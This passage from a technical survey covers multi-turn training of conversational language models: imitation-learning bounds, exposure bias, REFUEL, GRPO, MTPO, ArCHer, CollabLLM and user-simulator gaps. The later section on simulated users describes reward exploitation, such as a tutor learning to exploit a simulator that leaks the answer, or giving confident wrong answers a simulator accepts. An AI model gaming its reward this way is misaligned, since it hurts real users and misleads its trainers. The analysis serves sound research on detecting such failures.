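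The two error rates also aren't the same. DAgger requires the model to match the expert on messy histories as well as tidy ones, which is harder, so $\varepsilon'$ may well be larger than $\varepsilon$. DAgger's own guarantee uses the error of the best single policy on all the histories collected, and adds a term that doesn't grow with $H$. It also needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$.

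Step 3 is the more serious difficulty with conversation. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert, so they could consult an expert about any situation. With only a log of old lessons, no expert is available to write new replies. A stronger model can write them more cheaply than a person, though it may be unreliable on histories unlike those it was trained on.

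### A version for dialogue

Wang and colleagues carried the quadratic argument over to conversation. Their theorem compares a model $\pi$ with a reference policy, which can be the one that wrote the recorded conversations, $\pi_{\text{data}}$. Here $\varepsilon_h$ isn't an error rate. It measures how much the two policies' reply probabilities differ at turn $h$, averaged over histories from the reference policy. For each such history, one takes the difference in probability for every possible reply, ignores the signs, and adds them up. The result lies between 0 and 2. $\Delta_h$ is the same kind of distance between the histories that the two policies produce by turn $h$. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single turn and $J$ the expected total, then

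$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{data}})|\;\le\;R_{\max}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(\Delta_h+\varepsilon_h)\;\le\;R_{\max}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(H-h+1)\,\varepsilon_h$$

The proof bounds the mismatch one turn at a time. Both policies start from the same distribution of opening messages, so $\Delta_1=0$. At turn $h$, the difference in histories contributes at most $\Delta_h$ and the difference in replies at most $\varepsilon_h$, so the distributions of history and reply together are at most $\Delta_h+\varepsilon_h$ apart. The same user then answers both policies by the same rule, which can't increase this distance. Therefore $\Delta_{h+1}\le\Delta_h+\varepsilon_h$, and a difference in replies at the first turn counts again in the bound for every later turn.

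With five turns and a deviation of 0.02 at each, $\Delta_h$ is at most 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 at successive turns. The bound is then 0.30 times the maximum reward for a turn, compared with 0.10 if the histories didn't shift.

The quadratic growth depends on there being a reward at every turn. Wang and colleagues gave a reward only for the final result in their own experiments. Only the last term of the first sum then remains, and the five-turn bound falls from 0.30 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 if histories didn't shift. It now grows in proportion to the number of turns. (A second theorem of the same form covers a simulated user who behaves differently from a real one.)

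They read too much into the theorem when they take it as an explanation of why training on recorded histories fails over long conversations. The theorem limits the distance between the model and the tutors who wrote the data, whether the model is better or worse than they are. A model that has improved on the tutors at every turn is also some distance from them, and the same 0.30 applies to it. The theorem doesn't compare a model trained on recorded histories with one trained on its own histories.

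The bound is also likely to be very loose for ordinary text. Two tutors who always say the same thing in different words have $\varepsilon_h=2$, the maximum, even if their students learn equally well. Over five turns, the bound would then be $30R_{\max}$, although the two totals can't differ by more than $10R_{\max}$. With a deviation of 0.02, two policies' replies can be paired so that they are identical 99% of the time, and most fine-tuning changes a model's wording far more than that.

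The inequality for $\Delta_h$ supports the narrower claim that the more training changes a model's early replies, the more the recorded histories can differ from the ones it will encounter. The KL penalty in last-turn training applies only to final replies, so earlier replies, which come from the same parameters, can change without any penalty.

### When the length of the conversation drops out

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the classical bound is also too pessimistic about copying recorded behaviour. They proved that under certain conditions the loss from copying doesn't depend on the horizon.

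If a model gets 20 of the 1,000 replies wrong in 100 ten-turn lessons, its error rate is 2%, whether the mistakes are spread over 20 lessons or all fall in two. The classical argument uses only the error rate, so it has to allow for the first case, in which ten times as many lessons go wrong.

Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a conversation. The expert's conversation and the model's match until the first departure, so this chance is the same whichever of them generates the history, and the shift in histories adds nothing to the bound. If the total reward for a conversation is at most $R$, the model's expected reward is lower than the expert's by at most $R$ times the chance of a departure.

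Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on every reply keeps that chance low, because adding up $-\log\pi(y_h\mid s_h)$ over a conversation fits the probability of the conversation as a whole. With $n$ recorded conversations from an expert who always gives the same reply to the same history, the result is

$$\text{lost reward}\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the model could end up as, a measure of its flexibility, and $H$ appears nowhere. When one score covers the whole conversation, as in Gao and colleagues' set-up, $R$ is fixed and the length drops out entirely. When every turn earns a reward of up to 1, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound is linear, the kind of growth that had seemed to require an expert on call.

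Foster and colleagues also proved that no method of asking the expert during training can improve on this in general, even where mistakes are easy to repair. Asking the expert may still help for some kinds of models and tasks.

Four conditions matter for conversation:

- **The model must use the same parameters at every turn.** Language models do. If each turn had its own separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with $H$ and the length would come back.
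- **The model must be able to represent the expert.** This is more doubtful. A human tutor may be reacting to a student's face or last week's lesson, neither of which is in the text, and a small model may be unable to do everything that a large one did in the logs. Depending on how one measures the shortfall, its effect may again grow with the number of turns.
- **The formula above assumes an expert with one fixed reply to each history.** People vary theirs. For such experts the main term shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many conversations. The length still drops out if the total reward is bounded. If every turn earns its own reward, quadratic growth can return, and asking the expert doesn't always prevent it.
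- **Training must cover every assistant reply.** The proof works by keeping the whole conversation close to the expert's. Last-turn training doesn't cover the early replies, so it has no comparable guarantee. Nor does the result cover training that aims to do better than the recorded conversations, since its yardstick is the expert who produced them.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by having networks copy other networks of the same design, so that the copy could in principle match the original. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, longer episodes didn't significantly increase the loss. In a third task, which was closer to language, the model saw a string of open brackets of several kinds and had to close them all in the right order. The loss on this task rose with length. They attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex expert, and a measure of the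 expert network's complexity also rose with length. A long conversation could well resemble the bracket task more than walking, because there is more to keep track of in later turns.

They also constructed a two-step case where asking the expert helps greatly, for a reason unrelated to length. The expert's first move is very complicated, but recovering from a poor imitation of it is simple. A learner with only recordings has to master the complicated move. A learner trained with DAgger can get that move wrong and learn to recover at the second step, which takes only a handful of episodes. They call the example somewhat contrived, but a tutor's elaborate opening explanation may likewise be harder to copy than the habit of checking whether the student followed it.

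### Do language models recover by themselves?

The bounds describe only what can happen, so experiments are needed to determine whether errors accumulate in generated text. Two studies of word-by-word generation reach nearly opposite conclusions.

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a model the beginning of a Wikipedia article followed by either the real next words or words the model had generated. The model then wrote another 20 words. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have done much better after the real text, and the gap should have grown with the length of that text.

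On several automatic measures of quality and diversity, the model's continuations of real text scored at most about 1% better than its continuations of its own text, and the gap didn't clearly widen as the earlier text grew from 20 to 60 words. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave continuations of 60 words of real text 3.61 for quality and continuations of the model's own text 3.59. Their ratings for how well the continuation fitted the preceding text differed by about 3%, but He and colleagues point out that this comparison is slightly unfair, because it is harder to fit a continuation to a worse beginning.

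They then shuffled the words in the real text. This did hurt quality, by 6% to 10% on BLEU, but the damage shrank as the model wrote more after the shuffled passage. He and colleagues call this *self-recovery* and suggest that it stops errors from accumulating. In the terms of the two-state example, the chance of repair is well above zero even without special training.

Arora and colleagues found that errors accumulate as a model generates text. They gave a model 50-token prompts, had it continue for up to 512 tokens, and compared its word probabilities at each step with those of a fine-tuned model that served as the expert. The total error grew faster than linearly with length, in a curve they describe as near-quadratic. Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model's quality, doesn't capture this growth because it averages the error on recorded text, where the model never continues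 from its own words. Decoding methods with more accumulated error also produced more repetition. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, produced far more repetition than random sampling.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. For 500 steps, the theory allows accumulation to multiply the errors by up to 500. Arora and colleagues measured increases of roughly 39% and 61%, which are factors of about 1.4 and 1.6. The curve bends as the theory predicts, but these models were far from the worst case.

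The studies also measured different things. He and colleagues mostly used random sampling and short passages, and judged the quality of the next 20 words. Arora and colleagues added up differences from an expert over much longer texts, and found that these accumulated most with generation methods that favour likely words. A model prone to loops could look fine in the first study because the passages ended before most loops would start. But the expert in the second study was itself a language model trained on ordinary text, so its probabilities may be a poor guide once the text has become strange.

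Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards, and neither involved a user. A model could be very good at recovering from shuffled words and still be poor at recovering from a mistake like 3x − 4 = 18. Shuffled words mostly require it to write fluently from that point on. With the wrong equation, it has to notice that an earlier line is false and tell the student, who may by now have built two more steps on it.

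### What can go wrong when the reference writes the opening

The bounds so far apply to a model that imitates the recorded assistant. Developers often want a model that does better, so they try out alternative replies and score what follows. *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher*, which compared the six combinations of roll-in and rollout, proves that if the reference policy always supplies the roll-in, a learner can reach essentially perfect training results and still perform much worse in use than the reference.

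The proof needs only three decisions. Suppose a tutor can open by explaining the method or by asking the student to try first. The reference tutor always explains first, so no recorded history contains a failed attempt, even though the tutor would know how to respond to one.

Training includes both openings, and the reference tutor finishes the lesson each time. Both lessons end well, so training doesn't favour explaining over asking, and the learner may settle on asking. In use, the learner asks and the student's attempt fails. The learner then has to choose between two responses it has never practised, and it picks the wrong one half the time.

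Letting the learner finish the lesson itself would expose this problem, because asking would then get a poor score and the learner could go back to explaining. But in the paper's second example, the learner can't tell the two openings apart and picks one at random, so it keeps ending up in the unfamiliar situation however accurate the scores are. This matters for "multi-turn, mixed" training, where the rollout may pass through a failed attempt many times, but training never changes what the model says there.

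A language model can distinguish an explanation from a question, but it samples its replies at random, so it will sometimes take a path that it would usually avoid. Some students will also try the problem without being asked. The theorem concerns a reference that never reaches the situations that the learner reaches. A log that includes lessons by many different tutors would also contain failed attempts, so the counterexample would no longer apply.

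Rolling in with the learner avoids both failures because training then covers the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. The paper tested this on dependency parsing, where a program reads a sentence from left to right and determines which word each word depends on. Each cell gives the percentage of words attached correctly, first when the reference policy supplies the roll-in and then when the learner does.

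| Quality of the reference | Reference finishes | Mixture finishes | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.2 → 90.7 | 89.7 → 90.5 | 88.2 → 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 83.3 → 87.1 | 87.2 → 90.2 | 81.6 → 86.8 |
| Bad | 68.7 → 75.8 | 65.4 → 89.4 | 66.7 → 87.5 |

Rolling in with the learner's own policy gave better results than rolling in with the reference in eight of nine comparisons. The exception, in the top right cell of the table, contradicts the paper's claim that rolling in with the reference is always bad. The gain was largest with a bad reference, which chose its moves arbitrarily, and smallest when the reference was optimal and a mixture of the two policies finished the sentence. By analogy, recorded histories should do less harm when good assistants wrote them.

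On a second task, labelling each word's part of speech, the choice of roll-in never changed accuracy by more than 0.03 percentage points. One wrong label probably has little effect on later labels, whereas an early parsing mistake limits what the program can still build. Tutoring is presumably more like parsing, because the student builds on what the tutor has said. In a chat where someone asks five unrelated questions, which is more like labelling, the source of the earlier turns may hardly matter.

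## Training on conversations the model generates itself

When a tutoring model trains on its own lessons, a user simulator usually writes the student's replies, because people are too slow and expensive for the number of conversations involved.

### One training step

Wang and colleagues use a simple version of the procedure. For the tutor, it would go like this:

1. Take a student's opening message from a dataset, along with the correct answer to the problem.
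2. Have the model being trained write the first reply.
3. Give the simulator the conversation so far and the correct answer, and have it write the student's next message.
4. Let the model and the simulator alternate until the lesson ends.
5. Score the result. For maths problems, the score is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.
6. Make the tutor's replies more or less likely, depending on the score.

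Only the opening message comes from the dataset. The student's later messages stay in the history, but training doesn't teach the tutor to write them.

Most methods of this kind differ mainly in step 6. The lesson produces a single number, and three replies share the responsibility for it.

### One score for the whole lesson

Wang and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model hold several conversations from the same opening message and compares their scores. If conversation $i$ in a group of $G$ ends with reward $R_i$, its *advantage* is

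$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Every word the tutor wrote in conversation $i$ gets this same advantage. Training raises the probability of the word if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

Wang and colleagues use groups of 32, but a group of eight makes a simpler example. If two of the eight lessons end with the right answer, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each of the three replies in a successful lesson then gets an advantage of 1.73, and each of the three in a failed lesson gets −0.58. If all eight lessons succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

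This seems unfair to individual replies. In one of the failed lessons, the tutor may have opened with an excellent question and then made an arithmetic mistake in the third reply, and the question gets −0.58 along with the mistake. But the same question will appear in other lessons that go well. On average, the final score is therefore a correct estimate of $Q_h^{\pi}(s_h,y_h)$, the reply's long-run value, but a noisy one. (Dividing by the standard deviation does change how much weight each opening message gets.)

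Another source of noise is that the eight lessons share only their opening message. By the third turn, one student may have reached 3x = 30 while another is still stuck on the bracket. The third reply in the first student's lesson can get a positive advantage because that student had already nearly solved the equation.

The conversations also start going out of date as soon as training changes the model. Wang and colleagues limit this with clipping, which stops a batch from pushing a word's probability further up once it has risen by 28%, or further down once it has fallen by 20%.

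### REFUEL

Gao and colleagues' method, REFUEL, compares two conversations that are identical up to the reply being trained. Each round works as follows, with $\pi_t$ for the model at the start of round $t$:

1. Pick an opening message from the dataset and a turn $h$ at random.
2. Let $\pi_t$ and the user talk until it is the assistant's turn to give reply $h$. This produces the history $s_h$.
3. Sample two replies to it, $y$ and $y'$, from $\pi_t$.
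4. Have $\pi_t$ and the user finish both conversations, and score each as a whole. Call the scores $r$ and $r'$.
5. After collecting many such pairs, find the new model $\pi$ that minimises the average of

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y\mid s_h)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s_h)}\right]-(r-r')\right)^2$$

The bracket measures how far training has shifted the model towards $y$ and away from $y'$. The loss is zero when that shift, divided by $\eta$, equals the difference in final score, so a larger $\eta$ means a larger shift for the same difference. Only the two replies at turn $h$ enter the loss. The roll-in provides a realistic history, and the two endings provide the scores.

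With the simulated user, Gao and colleagues chose a random length of one to five turns, then a random turn within that length. This picks the first turn about 46% of the time and the fifth only 4% of the time. The first turn has no earlier assistant replies, so almost half of the pairs would have looked the same with recorded histories, apart from the endings. They ran only two rounds, each covering the whole dataset, and generated every history in a round with the model as it was when that round began.

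### Why a difference in scores is enough

The loss comes from a standard problem. At each history, the new model should choose replies with high long-run value, without moving too far from the old one:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_h)}\big[Q_h^{\pi_t}(s_h,y)\big]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)$$

The solution has the same form as in last-turn training, but with the long-run value in place of the immediate reward:

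$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s_h)=\frac{\pi_t(y\mid s_h)\,e^{\,\eta Q_h^{\pi_t}(s_h,y)}}{Z(s_h)}$$

Nobody can compute $Z(s_h)$, because it is a sum over every possible reply. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$Q_h^{\pi_t}(s_h,y)=\frac1\eta\left(\ln Z(s_h)+\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y\mid s_h)}\right)$$

and the same equation holds for $y'$, with the same $Z(s_h)$, since $Z$ depends only on the history. Subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

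$$Q_h^{\pi_t}(s_h,y)-Q_h^{\pi_t}(s_h,y')=\frac1\eta\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y\mid s_h)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y'\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s_h)}\right)$$

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that the two models can report. The left-hand side is unknown, but the finished conversations provide an estimate. By definition, $Q_h^{\pi_t}(s_h,y)$ is the average final score when the assistant gives reply $y$ and $\pi_t$ then carries on with the user to the end. Step 4 draws one conversation in exactly this way, so the expected value of $r$ is $Q_h^{\pi_t}(s_h,y)$. The same goes for $r'$, and therefore

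$$\mathbb{E}[\,r-r'\mid s_h,y,y'\,]=Q_h^{\pi_t}(s_h,y)-Q_h^{\pi_t}(s_h,y')$$

One pair of conversations can still be misleading. Write $f$ for the model's side of the loss (the bracket divided by $\eta$) and $\Delta Q$ for the true difference in value. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-(r-r'))^2\big]=(f-\Delta Q)^2+\mathrm{Var}(r-r')$$

Training can't change the variance, so the loss is lowest at $f=\Delta Q$ however noisy the endings are. This depends on $\pi_t$ finishing the conversations itself. If a stronger model finished them, the scores would measure each reply's value when a better tutor teaches the rest of the lesson.

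Many reinforcement learning methods train a separate *value model*, or critic, to predict how well things will go from a given point. REFUEL doesn't need one because it gets the values from finished conversations and stores what it learns about them in the probabilities of the model being trained. Its task is also easier, because it has to learn only which reply is better and by how much, while a value model must estimate how well the conversation is going overall.

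Gao and colleagues give a small example of the distinction. Two replies are both worth 1, and the only information about them is a label, +1 for one and −1 for the other. A value model that can only multiply the label by a weight can't output 1 for both. With a weight of 0, it correctly predicts the difference between their values, which is 0.

### A worked pair

A student opens with "I'm stuck on the one with the bracket", and the model samples two first replies. In $y$ it asks which step went wrong, and in $y'$ it explains how to multiply out a bracket. The model is currently a quarter as likely to produce $y$ as $y'$. Let $\eta=5$.

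Suppose the lesson with the question ends with a score of 1.0 and the lesson with the explanation ends with 0.6. The difference is 0.4, so the log-ratios should differ by $5\times0.4=2$. Fitting this pair alone would multiply the model's odds of choosing the question over the explanation by $e^2$, about 7.4.

Suppose the model finishes both lessons again from the same two replies, but this time the student answers the question less helpfully and both lessons end with 0.8. Their difference is 0, so fitting this pair alone would leave the odds unchanged. With both pairs in the dataset, the best fit is the average difference of 0.2. The log-ratios then differ by 1, the odds grow by a factor of about 2.7, and the question becomes roughly two thirds as likely as the explanation. The average loss falls from 0.08 to 0.04, and can't go lower because 0.04 is the variance of the two differences.

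A real run would rarely contain the same pair of replies twice, so the averaging happens across similar pairs, and it works only as far as the model generalises between them. The right size of $\eta$ depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Gao and colleagues set $\eta$ to 100 in the first round and 10 in the second.

### What the guarantee covers

After $N$ rounds, at least one of the models REFUEL has produced satisfies

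$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\;\le\;O\!\left(H\sqrt{\frac1N}+H\sqrt{C_s\,C_y\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $J$ is the expected final score, $\pi^*$ is any policy one would like to match, and $O$ hides a constant factor. The number $\varepsilon$ bounds the average squared error in fitting the differences in value. $C_s$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi^*$ reaches some history and how often the model in training reaches it, and $C_y$ is the same ratio for replies to a given history. Both have to stay finite in every round.

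The theorem usefully compares the model only with policies whose conversations the model already sometimes produces. Suppose an excellent tutor opens with the question in half of all lessons and the model does so in one lesson out of 200. $C_y$ is then at least 100. $C_s$ is also at least 100, because the tutor reaches the history that follows the question 100 times as often as the model does. Together, the two ratios multiply the effect of fitting errors by at least 100. If the model never asks the question, both ratios are infinite and the theorem provides no comparison with that tutor.

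Training on self-generated histories therefore does not solve exploration. If a student would understand the equation immediately with a picture of a balance, but the model never describes one, no pair will contain that description and it will never be scored. A reply that the model gives once in 1,000 attempts would appear in around 130 of 64,000 pairs, though usually with different students. One that it gives once in ten million attempts would almost certainly never appear. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this type can't explore strategically, and say that adding recorded data to the algorithm and its analysis would be straightforward.

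The ratio $C_s$ has the same form as the one in Kakade and Langford's bound, but the training histories come from the model's own conversations. $C_s$ may be small if the pretrained model already teaches fairly well. The theorem assumes a uniformly random starting model, which would produce gibberish in language. With only two rounds, the term $H\sqrt{1/N}$ is also too large for the bound to guarantee anything about a score between 0 and 1. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting how well a particular run will do.

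### Predicting how a conversation will end

REFUEL has to finish a second conversation for each pair. Other methods train a value model to judge the turns within a single conversation. In the tutoring example, the question leads to an average score of 0.9 and the explanation to 0.7. The model asks the question a fifth of the time and explains otherwise, so the value of the opening position is 0.74. Asking then has an advantage of $0.9-0.74=0.16$. If a wrong third reply later spoils the lesson, the predicted score drops at that reply, so training penalizes it and still credits the question. GRPO would not have credited the question in that lesson.

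*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) uses a value model of this kind with preferences between whole conversations. The current model holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model compares them after both end. Lang and colleagues compare whole conversations because judging turns one at a time can undervalue clarifying questions, as in the earlier tutoring example.

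Their method, MTPO, looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. It doesn't assume that every conversation has a score, because a judge may prefer lesson A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can represent that. MTPO compares the model's conversations with other conversations by the same model. The value of a reply is the chance that the conversation containing it will beat a fresh one, less a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The fresh conversation begins at the opening message, unlike the two conversations in a REFUEL pair. A reply can therefore be the best available at turn 3 and still have a low value because the tutor's earlier replies had already weakened the conversation.

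Lang and colleagues proved that an idealised version of MTPO, with a separate table entry for every history, approaches the equilibrium. To test the practical version, they built a setting in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model with its own preferred way of learning. With 3-billion-parameter models, Gemini Ultra preferred the conversations of the better MTPO variant to those of a model trained with single-turn RLHF 95% of the time. With 770-million-parameter models, the figure was 72%. Gemini Ultra had also provided the preference labels for training, so these results show how well the models learned its preferences, not whether a student would learn more.

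They also tried finishing the conversation after each of two replies, judging the results, and using these judgements for single-turn training. This did no better than having a judge estimate each reply's effect on the conversation. The RLHF model trained on finished conversations was preferred over the other 48.5% of the time. One explanation they offer is that such judgements become inaccurate once training changes the model that would finish the conversation. REFUEL avoids this by generating new endings in each round.

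Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, go further and let the value model replace the ending altogether. Their method has two levels:

- **Across turns**, a value model learns from stored conversations. It adjusts its estimate for a reply towards any immediate reward plus its own estimate for the history after the user's next message. Information about the final result in this way spreads backwards from turn to turn.
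- **Within a turn**, the current model writes a new reply to a stored history, and the value model scores it. Training then treats this score as if it came from a reward model in ordinary single-reply RLHF.

The stored histories come from all the model's earlier interactions, so older versions of the model wrote many of them. Only the new reply is certain to come from the current model. This is a milder mismatch than the one in recorded data, since a model usually resembles its recent versions more than it resembles a human tutor. In a city-guessing game, training was unstable when only the latest 48 conversations were kept, and steadier with larger stores.

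Reusing conversations in this way also reduces the number needed for training. In Twenty Questions, where the model had to guess one of 157 words, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 conversations to reach a score for which PPO needed more than 100,000. However, the model may learn to write replies that the value model scores too highly. With fresh conversations, the model tries out such replies and the value model can learn that they fail. Zhou and colleagues also trained variants on recorded games alone. One that trained the policy directly against the value model scored −20, the lowest possible score, while imitating the recorded games gave −16.8. Another variant, which stayed close to the recorded replies, reached −14.1. So having the current model write the final reply isn't enough if the conversation doesn't continue far enough to show whether that reply works.

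A much simpler baseline in the same experiments kept the best 10% of recent conversations and trained the model to imitate them. Every turn of a successful conversation got credit, including the poor ones. The model learned quickly but then usually stopped improving.

### Looking a few turns ahead

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores a reply by simulating several continuations of the conversation and averaging their scores. This again estimates long-run value, but the simulation stops after a fixed number of turns. The score combines task success, a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and a penalty for length.

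In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately provides code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Another asks about the user's requirements. A judge of helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored zero on a test of correctness, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher after two or three more simulated turns, since the user's answers led to a correct function.

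In a test on document editing, looking ahead generally improved the results, and Wu and colleagues recommend looking two turns ahead to balance performance against computation. This seems to conflict with Lang and colleagues' finding that finished conversations brought no gain. The studies differ in tasks, models and training methods, so it would be rash to favour either result, but looking ahead evidently doesn't help in every set-up.

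CollabLLM has offline and online versions, which differ in where the conversation history comes from. The offline versions use a dataset of conversations simulated before training. For supervised fine-tuning, the procedure ranks candidate replies at each turn and adds the best one to the history. These histories are probably better than those the model would normally produce, so the model may rarely train on histories that contain its own worse replies. In the online versions, the current model takes part in the simulations, and the scores reflect its behaviour as it changes. Online DPO did slightly better than offline DPO on every measure (for example, 16.5% against 15.5% accuracy on maths problems), but it started from the offline model and so had also received more training.

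In a study with 201 people writing documents, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%, so the gains extended beyond simulated users. However, rewarding questions also led the model to ask them when it didn't need to. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

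| Method | Earlier assistant turns | How a reply gets its score | Turns that get credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on full rollouts | current model | final score compared with its group | all, equally |
| REFUEL | current model | difference between two finished conversations | one random turn per pair |
| MTPO | current model | preference between whole conversations, divided up by a value model | all, separately |
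| ArCHer | current and older versions of the model | value model's prediction | all, separately |
| CollabLLM, offline fine-tuning | best-ranked replies, fixed before training | average over short simulated continuations | all, separately |

### A user who follows a script

Gao and colleagues also tested REFUEL without a simulator, keeping the user's recorded messages in order while the model wrote all the assistant's turns. The next user message then comes not from $T(\cdot\mid s_h,y_h)$ but from

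$$x_{h+1}\sim T(\cdot\mid x_1,\ldots,x_h)$$

and the assistant's replies have dropped out. A reply can still affect later turns, because the model rereads it, and it is part of the conversation that the reward model scores. The model can therefore learn to build on its own earlier work, stay consistent with it, and correct a mistake without being told. REFUEL still came out ahead of last-turn training in this setting. The user's messages are also ones that people really wrote, at least in the Anthropic dialogues that Gao and colleagues used.

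Scripted user messages can't react to the model's replies. In one example, a user asks for pranks to play on a classmate. Two models refuse, and both then receive the next scripted message, "i guess a specific one". The original assistant had presumably asked what sort of prank the user wanted, so the message makes little sense after a refusal.

Scripted replies affect clarifying questions most. If the tutor asks which step went wrong, the scripted student ignores the question and says whatever comes next in the recording. The question uses a turn and brings in no information, so training may discourage it even though a real student would have answered. Training can also discourage mistakes too little. When the tutor multiplies out the bracket wrongly, the scripted 3x = 30 puts the lesson back on track without the tutor's help, so the model learns that its mistake did little harm.

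## The simulated user and its errors

Unlike a scripted student, a simulated one reacts to the tutor's reply, though not always as a real student would. Real users choose their next message by a rule $T_{\text{real}}$, and the simulator uses a rule $T_{\text{sim}}$. In recorded conversations, real users react to replies that the model being trained did not write. In conversations with a simulator, that model writes the replies, but the user's messages follow $T_{\text{sim}}$ instead of $T_{\text{real}}$.

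### How prompted users differ from people

The simplest simulator is an ordinary assistant model instructed to play a user. The instruction doesn't undo the earlier training that made the model helpful and thorough. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such a model stays in its role. In one test, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, refrained from answering in only 38.85% of 2,000 trials. In another test, the assistant couldn't answer a question and suggested changing the subject. GPT-4o stuck to the original question 71% of the time and otherwise accepted the suggestion.

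Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulators with people directly. They used τ-bench, a test in which an assistant with access to a company's database serves airline and shop customers. In 165 tasks, 451 people played the customers, and then 31 language models played the same customers with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with a simulator.

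The simulated customers made the job easier. They gave their details at the start, stayed polite, and tended to try another approach where a person might have complained. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), another study of customer-service conversations, also found that simulated users were more polite. 39.2% of their messages contained a politeness marker such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9% of people's.

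Zhou and colleagues combined several such measures into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Better prompting may not close this gap easily. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The true gap could be larger, because the people in the study were playing a part. A traveller who had really missed a flight would probably be less patient than a paid participant.

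Some training methods also use the simulated user's reported satisfaction as a reward. That looks risky, because Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the assistant as much more human-like than people did and reported more willingness to use it again.

### How training exploits the difference

A simulated student often has the correct answer so it can tell whether the tutor is making progress. Suppose the tutor asks, "What do you think x is?" A student who is stuck on the bracket doesn't know, but a simulator that draws on the answer it was given replies 10. The tutor agrees, the final answer is right, and the lesson gets a reward of 1. Training then makes the tutor more likely to ask that question.

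The table gives made-up average scores for two ways of teaching.

| Tutor's approach | With the simulator | With real students |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the steps | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Asks for the answer | 0.95 | 0.40 |

If the tutor initially asks for the answer in 5% of lessons, its average score is 0.76 with the simulator and 0.685 with real students, so the simulator looks fairly accurate. Training then makes the tutor ask more often, because asking scores well with the simulator. Once the tutor always asks, its simulated score has risen to 0.95 and its real score has fallen to 0.40.

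Wang and colleagues describe a second kind of exploitation, in which the assistant learns to give confident wrong answers because the simulator accepts them. This is a danger when the user's approval affects the reward. In their experiments, however, the reward depends on a comparison with the correct answer or a target document, so a leaked answer can raise it but approval alone can't. They argue that prompted simulators encourage exploitation but don't measure how often their models exploited the simulator.

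*LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on training tool-using assistants, has more direct evidence. The same language model played the user in two training runs, once at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its messages very predictable, and once at 1.0, which makes them more varied. The assistant trained with the predictable user kept scoring well with that user but got worse with a different simulator. The assistant trained with the varied user held up better.

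Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found a milder version of this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant with a prompted user and scored its conversations from 0 to 100. With the same user, its score rose from 68.5 to 88.5. With a user model trained on real people's messages, it rose from 60.9 to only 72.9, whereas an assistant trained with that user model reached 82.5. The prompted user had therefore taught the assistant something, but part of the gain didn't transfer. (The language models that provided the training rewards also judged this test, so the assistants may have learned to please them too.)

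An assistant doesn't always do best with the simulated user it trained with. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), two models of different sizes each played the user in one training run. After four passes through the tasks, the assistants had advantages of 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points with their own users. After eight passes, this pattern had disappeared. The change could be noise, since there were only 34 test tasks and one run per user, but it is a reason not to infer exploitation from a single checkpoint.

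### Simulator error over several turns

Wang and colleagues' second theorem, Theorem 3.2, bounds how misleading a simulator can be. It keeps the assistant's policy $\pi$ fixed and changes only the user. At turn $h$, the simulator's error is

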